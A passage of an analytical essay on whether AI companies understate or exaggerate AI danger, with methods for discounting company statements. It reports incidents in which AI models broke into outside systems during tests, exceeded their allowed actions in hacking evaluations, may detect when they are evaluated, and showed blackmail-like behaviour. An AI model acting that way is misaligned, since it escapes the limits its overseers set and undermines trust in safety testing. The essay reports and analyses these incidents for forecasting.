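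Several AI companies once promised to pause development if their models reached specified levels of danger, and a reader could reasonably have worried less as a result. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments, according to a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Of the nine companies graded in this latest assessment, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

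There are reasons to give the grades somewhat less weight. Seven reviewers awarded them, and several were prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI, so a different panel might have been more generous. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and inspect. But whether a company has dropped a written commitment is a matter of record and depends little on the reviewers' opinions.

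Anthropic's case is well documented because its chief executive argued about it in public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin listed nine actions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concerns. One was the third version of its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for when to slow down or add safeguards, which no longer commits it to stopping unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Another was a letter to Congress about incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of "misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter.

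Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including support for California's 2025 law on advanced models, strict biological filters, a delay in releasing Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These are good evidence that Anthropic cares about some dangers more than a purely commercial firm would. They don't resolve the complaint about the pause, because the old policy gave readers grounds for reassurance that turned out to be temporary. Flexibility may also be wise if a company that stops alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead, but that risk was just as real when Anthropic made the promise.

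### Warnings from staff

Some employees describe the danger in stronger terms than their companies do in their documents. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was "acting responsibly". City AM reported that he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which it had already weakened, according to the July index.

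Coxon's accusations were mostly about where the companies were heading, and they didn't include a hidden test result. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's comments from inside Anthropic, still thought the risk from existing models was low. The resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had misdescribed the models it was selling, but better evidence that its calm tone about its safeguards didn't reflect everyone's view of what came next.

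Two months later, on November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

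"Many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The story also doesn't contradict the August risk report, which covered models up to July. But it does mean that anyone relying on published reports in November was reading about weaker models. Published reports can together understate the danger even if no single report does, and the understatement grows whenever companies build models faster than they write about them.

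### Reasons for silence

Companies sometimes have a good reason to publish less than they know. A detailed account of how a model could help with an attack might help an attacker, and a list of tricks that get past a company's monitoring could teach people, or later models, how to evade it. The examples missing from Anthropic's public report may have been of this sort.

Competition is another reason, and it is harder for outsiders to judge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published report. It said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't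 discuss. Helping a rival go faster may well be dangerous, so the reason could be sincere, but a company protecting only its market position could give the same one. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, so publishing it might not have settled anything.

The need for secrecy doesn't justify every omission, however. A company can keep its test questions private and still say what score would have changed its conclusion, which is most of what Stein-Perlman asked for. There is also no security reason to stop publishing how much electricity it took to train a model.

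### Bad news the companies published

The strongest evidence against the charge that AI companies understate danger is that they have published things that make them look bad. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the four break-ins that the company later disclosed to investors. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company told everyone affected. Mowshowitz, who is critical of Anthropic's safety record, credited its August risk report with revealing alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. In one case, agents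 with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

Companies don't always get to choose whether such news comes out. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do during hacking tests. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that this had happened in nine of 43 runs and had affected real people and organisations. The model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain the behaviour this time. Hugging Face could presumably have gone public as well, and a company earns less credit for admitting an incident when more people outside it know what happened.

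Anthropic's search is more impressive, because outsiders might never have found all four cases. It also shows that an honest company can undercount. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth among records the scan had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The count announced in July was therefore one too low, and the mistake came to light because an outside evaluator was about to look at the files.

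## Do AI companies exaggerate danger because it sells?

Some critics think the bad news that AI companies publish is a form of advertising. A company that warns its product could end civilisation also tells investors that the product is powerful. If these critics are right, a reader who corrects only for understated danger will overestimate the danger.

### The case that fear sells

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the most developed version of this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies defend themselves by talking about harm that hasn't happened yet, whereas cigarette companies asked for more evidence of present harm. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor next to extinction, and makes the people who built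 the technology seem like the only ones able to control it. He notes that even the nuclear power industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played them down.

His evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

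This sequence would look much the same if nobody had planned it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and alarmed many people who had nothing to sell. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and suggested, as a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT had caused both. It also noted that academics, politicians and philanthropists had signed the May statement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning body, so this reply also comes from an interested party. But the EU's 2024 AI Act kept its rules on present harms such as discrimination in hiring and added duties for the makers of the most powerful models, so if the companies meant to distract legislators, they had limited success.

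Ordinary readers don't seem to be easily distracted from AI's present harms either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In one experiment people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the larger repeat the rating rose by 0.11, a change that could easily be chance.

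However, the participants saw only five headlines, and they were members of the public. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the result leaves open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention, which are the main subjects of Kayser-Bril's argument.

Other critics think the companies want regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Rules can favour large firms by imposing fixed costs. A safety licence priced at $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with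 $50 million.

Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that an AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher rules in response. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to shut out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Both men had interests of their own, since Sacks is a technology investor and Meta was giving away the weights of its models.

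The timing of AI companies' warnings made people more suspicious in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that within a fortnight, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed for an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quotes the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who said that the talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic had offered to pause only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Hardly anyone expects that condition to hold, so Anthropic probably won't have to pause.

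Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told the same reporters that "the real danger is not in the future" but in present job losses, surveillance and concentration of power. Her objection applies even to executives who sincerely believe their warnings about extinction, because they could still be directing attention to the wrong problem.

### What happened with Claude Mythos

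Arguments about motive are hard to settle, but one warning was specific enough to check. In *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), Anthropic said that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found "thousands" of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three that developers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

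Anthropic restricted access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage credits and said it would report publicly within 90 days. It also announced the price they would pay once the credits ran out.

According to *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the 244-page system card gave no count of the flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). The claim of "thousands" appeared only in the announcement and a launch blog post.

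In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested the model with a layer of protection switched off, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played", he wrote. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, added an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, in which eight cheap open models all spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had cited as an example. But Fort had shown those models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system, which is much harder.

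*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, provided the best outside evidence. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

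These results support part of Marcus's case. No one was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. It also described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. But a further improvement came within weeks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It had also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed to finish, in three of ten.

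The flaws themselves took longer to check. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
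| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed so far | 75 |

About 62% of the flaws that people checked were as serious as Mythos had rated them. If the same share holds for all 6,202 flaws in Mythos's count, the true number is nearly 3,900, so "thousands" was right, but the count was about 60% too high. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. It said Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier.

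The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost nothing had been fixed, and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. As one of his readers pointed out, he gave no data for that last claim. The Firefox figures count against it, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The low number of fixes is also poor evidence that the flaws were imaginary, since some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

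In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the project's public ledger when it was almost five months old. Of 26,153 findings of every severity, 2,736 had reached the ledger. Developers had fixed 202, while Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real.

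We can't settle that question from the ledger yet, because most of its entries were still waiting for an answer. If all of those are real, about 91% of the ledger's entries will have been sound. If they turn out like the 449 that had a result, 45% will have been. The true figure is probably closer to 91%, since withdrawing a mistaken report is quicker than repairing a real flaw, and outside firms had confirmed most of the flaws they checked.

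Garrity's other findings are harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 flaws as fixed by developers, twice as many as its ledger showed.

So Anthropic overstated how serious the average flaw was and published its evidence late and untidily, but its central warning was true. Capability claims follow much the same pattern, and this warning was itself a claim about capability.

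In June, Marcus also criticized a pattern he called "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, since Anthropic had started selling a model of the same class two months after calling such models too dangerous. He traced the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it was holding back its language model GPT-2. Several people who worked on that announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

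Releasing Fable 5 was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it meant to sell models like Mythos once it had safeguards for them. The speed of the release is harder to explain. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. By June 12 it was selling Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough". Either the safeguards improved a great deal in three weeks or one of the two statements was inaccurate. The UK institute's early progress towards a universal jailbreak suggests that the second was too confident.

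### Fears that came before the product

Some of the warnings began before there was AI to sell, which suggests that those weren't invented to sell it. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, though it dealt with problems like a cleaning robot that breaks things, not with extinction.

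Marcus takes the GPT-2 episode as proof that exaggerating danger is an old trick, but OpenAI had no commercial product in February 2019, and people who sincerely worried about misuse would have acted the same way. However, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month later and needed investors, so a reputation for building alarming machines was already useful to it.

A founder who feared AI early on didn't make up the fear for the share sale. But a long-held belief can later become good for business, so the founder may now state it inaccurately, or the company may mention it when it isn't relevant.

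### What the warnings cost

Warnings that hurt the company are harder to dismiss as advertising. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The government cited security concerns and relaxed the controls on June 30 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic had spent the spring telling officials how dangerous such models could be, which at least made the order easier to justify.

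The loss was small beside what was at stake in the share sale. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in May at $47 billion a year and its valuation at $965 billion. Even if all its revenue had stopped for the 18 days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion, and it still had its other models to sell. Warnings that raised its valuation by a quarter of one per cent would have covered that. The shutdown may even have been good publicity for the models, since it led the British government to study how losing access to them would affect Britain's economy. Still, Anthropic could not have known in April that a ban would be so short, and few companies would risk one for the sake of marketing.

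The subpoenas are weaker evidence. CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent them to Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked about safety incidents and safeguards, so it was investigating what the companies had done. A company that had the same incidents but never mentioned extinction could have received the same subpoena, though perhaps later, because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed some of the incidents themselves.

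Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so increasing opposition to new data centres. His complaint counts against the theory that fear sells, particularly since he made it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. But Amodei replied that warnings were not the main cause of the public's hostility, which he called "a crisis of trust". If he is right, the warnings harm the industry less than Baker thinks, and so are weaker evidence of sincerity.

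Amodei also answered the charge of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or spending on training. This answers the fixed-cost argument well, because an exempt start-up pays nothing, but it is a weaker answer to LeCun. A large developer of open models would not be exempt, and it would struggle to meet any rule that requires withdrawing or monitoring a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room" for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but that phrase is too vague to show how much the rules would allow.

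### The warning in the prospectus

Until 2026 Anthropic could talk about extinction at little legal risk. In September, the news site The State of AI observed that the company would soon have to put its beliefs in a filing that its officers and directors sign. The October prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, including a warning, which Ortutay quotes, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. Reuters counted about 80 pages of risks in the September draft's 261-page main body, compared with 48 pages describing the business (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

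The filing is reasonable evidence that Anthropic does not think the risk of extinction is zero, but almost no evidence on whether the company exaggerates it. Defenders of the company argue that nobody would repeat a marketing line where a false statement is punishable, but the punishment is mostly for understating risk. Shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out, but hardly over an unnecessary warning, since it has not cost them anything. Lawyers would therefore want extinction on the list even if the company's managers thought it very unlikely.

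Investors could in theory supply the missing penalty for exaggerating danger by paying less for shares in a company whose warnings frighten them. That works only if they believe the warnings, and investors who have read many prospectuses tend to skim the risk factors as a formality.

Specific passages are more informative than the page count. Anthropic wrote that models may know when it is evaluating them, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company stresses safety to win business customers, so that admission weakens its pitch, and a generic list of dangers would not include it. The draft also warned of behaviour "resembling blackmail", which is unlikely to help sell a product for the office.

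Other passages look more like selling. In their letter, the founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", which is close to the guardian role Kayser-Bril describes. Anthropic said "the market will reward" building safe systems, although it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety, though earlier in September it had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

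### Telling sincerity from marketing

A warning helps show whether a company is sincere or cynical only if one kind of company would be much more likely to give it. Both would be equally likely to say "Our model is so good at hacking that we dare not release it" about a strong model. "Our monitoring missed something" is better evidence of sincerity, because it reveals no impressive ability and makes the company look careless. Anthropic's admission that one of its biological filters had a gap for eleven months is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than anything it said about Mythos in April.

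Statements by staff that hurt their employer are useful for the same reason. When Evan Hubinger warned in September that AI could kill everyone, he added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. A marketing department would surely have cut that admission, even if it had allowed the warning.

When a company's actions conflict with its words, the actions should count for more. Amodei has listed keeping Mythos Preview off general sale for two months as a sacrifice, but it may have been a smaller one than it seems. Computing power is scarce, according to the prospectus, so Anthropic might have had to ration an expensive model anyway. Its other releases went on as before. In September it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to pace themselves. He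 might answer that a company that slows down alone only loses its influence, but he could say that whether or not he was sincere.

Two other kinds of evidence would help more than any of these. The first is whether the warnings continue once they no longer serve a purpose. If they are marketing for a share sale, they should fade after it, but if the people giving them believe in the danger, they should grow more insistent as models improve. The second is internal correspondence. If executives privately put the chance of catastrophe far below the figures they give in interviews, the critics are right. Outsiders would most likely find this out through lawsuits, as they did with tobacco companies.

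### How both charges can be true

AI companies can be guilty of both exaggerating danger and understating it, because the two charges concern different dangers. A company could play up a distant catastrophe, which makes its technology seem powerful and gives nobody grounds to sue today. It could also play down the harm its products are doing now and the weakness of its safeguards, which could lose it customers and court cases. It could do all this without making a false statement, and without anyone inside having planned it.

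Some critics describe Anthropic this way. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has from the start put too much weight on possible future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. The article also mentions that people have used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. The low scores that Reuel's team gave Anthropic for its reporting on everyday harms fit Khlaaf's criticism.

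The part of the combined charge about present harm is therefore fairly well supported for Anthropic, though it rests on thin reporting rather than proof that the harm is large. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring somewhat support the part about safeguards. But Anthropic has also voluntarily disclosed failures of its safeguards and worsening answers to suicidal users, which a company following this strategy consistently would have kept quiet.

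The claim that companies play up distant danger has the least support. The Mythos warning doesn't support it, because that warning was about an existing ability and mostly held up. There is no agreed estimate of extinction risk to measure exaggeration against, and some careful readers thought the prospectus understated the risk. The pattern also varies by company. Altman has dismissed a rival's warning as marketing while issuing plenty of his own, and LeCun made his complaint while at Meta, which had much more to gain from calm. The critics have shown that warnings of catastrophe can be profitable and that Anthropic knows it, which is a good reason not to treat such a warning as an admission against the company's interest.

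## How much should a forecaster discount a company's statement?

Discounting a company's statement means moving one's estimate back toward what one would have believed without it, because the company has an interest in what people believe. How far to move depends on how often the company would have said the same thing if it weren't true. Companies can profit from warnings as well as boasts, so a forecaster can't simply believe whatever sounds bad for the company.

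### Would the company have said it anyway?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can do a bookkeeper's work for a day without help. The company then announces that it can. Say the company had a 90% chance of announcing this if the model has the ability and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because a company with a weaker model might announce the same thing after a few good demonstrations.

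In 1,000 such cases, the model would have the ability in 300, and the company would announce it in 270 of those. The model would lack the ability in the other 700, and the company would announce it anyway in 420. So 270 of the 690 announcements would be true, and after an announcement the forecaster should put the chance that the model has the ability at 39%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is the probability that the company would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the company would make it if it were false. Here that is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 1.5 makes them 4.5 to 7, which is 39%. If the company would be equally likely to make the statement either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 30%.

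An admission can be much stronger evidence than a boast, even if a company with something to admit is only a third as likely to say so as a company with something to boast about. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the company's monitoring has a serious gap, and the company then admits one. Companies don't like admitting this, so a company with such a gap might say so with a probability of only 0.3. But a company with sound monitoring would hardly ever say it, perhaps with probability 0.05 after misreading its own records. The admission is therefore six times as likely if the gap exists, which raises the forecaster's probability to 72%.

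These probabilities are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to the smallest one, the probability that a company with sound monitoring would make the admission. Belief rises to 56% if that probability is 0.1, but only to 39%, the same as for the boast, if it is 0.2. A value of 0.2 may be about right for a warning that also advertises the product, such as one about a model's remarkable hacking skill. Critics who think that fear sells are in effect saying that this probability is high.

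A forecaster can treat silence the same way. Suppose a company with a gap in its monitoring either admits it (probability 0.3) or says nothing (0.7). A company without a gap publishes a clean result (0.55), says nothing (0.4), or mistakenly admits to a gap (0.05). Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, which raises the forecaster's belief in a gap from 30% to 43%. This is a much smaller change than Milgrom's advice to assume the worst would imply, because many companies without a gap also stay silent. If they stayed silent with a probability of only 0.1, silence would raise the belief to 75%.

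In this example, a clean result proves there is no gap, because no company with a gap publishes one. Real companies sometimes miss a gap because their tests are weak. If a fifth of the companies with gaps published a clean result and only half stayed silent, a clean result would lower the probability of a gap from 30% to about 13%, and silence would raise it only to 35%.

Repeating a boast adds little evidence. A launch post, an interview and a press briefing by the same company are usually one statement in three places, so the forecaster should count them once. Counting them as three independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise belief from 30% to 59%.

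### Allow for choosing the best

When a company tries several versions of a model and reports the best score, that score is probably too high, even if the test was fair. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that choosing the option that looks best can be a good decision. But it is a mistake to take that option's score at face value, because options look best partly through luck.

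If the versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the size of the error depends on how many versions the company tried. The table gives the error in standard deviations of the chance variation, and in points for a test with a standard error of 2.2 points, Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond.

| Versions tried | Best score too high by | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard deviations | 1.2 |
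| 5 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The error grows slowly with the number of versions, so a forecaster who doesn't know that number can subtract two standard deviations and will rarely be far wrong if there were between ten and 100.

The correction is too large if versions of a model tend to get the same questions right, because then their luck is partly shared. It is also too large if some versions really are better. Suppose five versions differ in quality by as much as chance moves their scores. The winner's score will be about 0.8 standard deviations too high instead of 1.2, and half of its lead over the average version will be real.

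Singh and colleagues showed that private testing undermines Chatbot Arena's scoring. The site uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes an unbiased sample of results, and a company breaks that assumption when it withdraws its weaker entries. The two identical copies the researchers entered scored 17 points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15. On that basis, the best of Meta's 27 private versions would have gained about 30 points by luck alone, enough to win 54% of votes against an equally good model. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single pair.

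The same reasoning applies to choosing benchmarks. If two equal models take ten tests, and chance moves the gap between them by about 3 points on each, one model will lead by a little over 3 points on average on the three tests that most favour it. A forecaster can avoid this arithmetic by waiting for a retest of the chosen version, since the luck won't carry over.

### Subtract the expected bias and widen the range

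Medical statisticians often have to combine studies that they know are flawed. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) proposed a fairly simple way to do it. (This is Rebecca Turner, not the Turner who studied antidepressants.) Because a study's bias usually isn't known exactly, they subtract the expected bias and then widen the margin of error to allow for being wrong about it.

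They tried this on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. The injection stops the women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a proper randomised trial. Several compared treated women with others who had given birth years earlier, and doses varied. The researchers first imagined an ideal version of each study. They compared the real study with the ideal one to find faults in how it was run, and compared the ideal one with their own question to judge how relevant the study was.

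Working separately, each researcher then estimated how large an effect each possible fault might produce if the injection did nothing. They gave ranges that they thought had a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, because people estimate ranges better at moderate confidence than at near certainty. The researchers pooled their answers afterward.

In one Swedish study, the unadjusted odds of forming antibodies were 0.24 times as high with the injection as without it (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.10). Adjusting for the biases that didn't depend on the size of the treatment's effect raised this to 0.39 (0.05 to 3.04), so the study was no longer very informative on its own. Adjusting all eight studies for all the biases changed the combined figure from 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56), slightly in the treatment's favour. The main change was greater uncertainty, as if the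 studies had included about 35 cases instead of 90.

The largest study lost the most, because its size had made it look very precise but did nothing to remove bias. The same thing happens with AI benchmarks. Suppose a company reports 80% on an agent benchmark with a standard error of 2 points, which gives a 95% range of 76 to 84. Suppose also that companies' scores on such tests are 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The best estimate is then 77. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 4 and 16, so its standard error is about 4.5 and the range is 68 to 86. Using ten times as many questions would only narrow the range to between 69 and 85.

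An outside test helps more than a bigger test by the company. Suppose an outsider's test gives a score of 72 with a standard error of 3, and outsiders tend to score 2 points too low, give or take 3, because they don't know how to get the best from the model. The adjusted outside score is then 74. Combining it with the company's discounted score, weighting each by its precision, gives 75, with a range of 69 to 81. Taking both original scores at face value would give the company's more than twice the weight of the outsider's and produce an estimate of 78, with a range of 74 to 81.

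*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, by Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, describes two sources of figures for bias, the average measured across many past studies and experts' judgement of the particular study, and sets out to combine them. For AI, Donahue's five-point gap between developers' and outsiders' scores is a measured bias, but the example splits it because part of the gap comes from outsiders' scores falling short of what the models can do. For most claims about danger, forecasters have only judgement. Even a well-measured average can mislead about individual cases, as it did with antidepressants, so forecasters have good reason to widen the range as well as shift it.

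The team thought people should judge a study's likely bias without knowing its results wherever possible. A forecaster should similarly decide how much to discount a company's number before looking at it. The team's method doesn't deal with selective reporting, which they said to confront first, so a forecaster should correct for the chance that the company reported only the best of several versions before subtracting anything else.

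### What would the company never lie about?

Some statements need almost no discount, even from a speaker with a strong interest, because a lie would be ruinous. *Bounded Distrust*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this with American news. A liberal who thinks Fox News is badly biased will still believe its live footage of a stadium shooting, because inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything the network has done. A conservative can reason the same way about the Washington Post. It ran an article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx, which Alexander found misleading, but most of the article's statements were literally true, and it relied on phrases like "that might be because". The conservative can still believe the Post's reports that nobody rigged the 2020 election, because every major institution had examined that question.

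Alexander argues that every biased source follows rules. Breaking some of them draws complaints only from its usual critics, while breaking others would cause a giant scandal. If an AI company invented a benchmark score for a model on sale, it would probably face a scandal within days. Choosing flattering benchmarks, or comparing its model's best setting with a rival's ordinary one, draws some complaints from specialists. Dropping a promise to pause has resulted in a low grade from a nonprofit. A forecaster can therefore believe the reported score, doubt the comparison, and give the promise very little weight.

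The exact wording matters too. Alexander describes a Soviet government that announces a good harvest, which experienced listeners take as terrible news because it didn't say "glorious". Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk is a milder example. It helps to compare a statement with a stronger one the company could have written. "Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours" is weaker than "there isn't one", and a company would want to make the stronger claim if it honestly could.

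Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust* that the idea is true and important, but that the skill is difficult and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern stops working once people rely on it. If readers trust any sentence that contains a number, companies will put numbers in more sentences. The rules for AI companies are also based on a short record. Yann LeCun's admission that Meta "fudged" its Llama 4 results suggests that a company can come closer to lying than outsiders expect. The rules are weakest for models that never go on sale, because lies about them would be hardest to catch. They also protect only against lies. Anthropic's first count of its models' break-ins was presumably honest but one too low.

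### Why readers get it wrong

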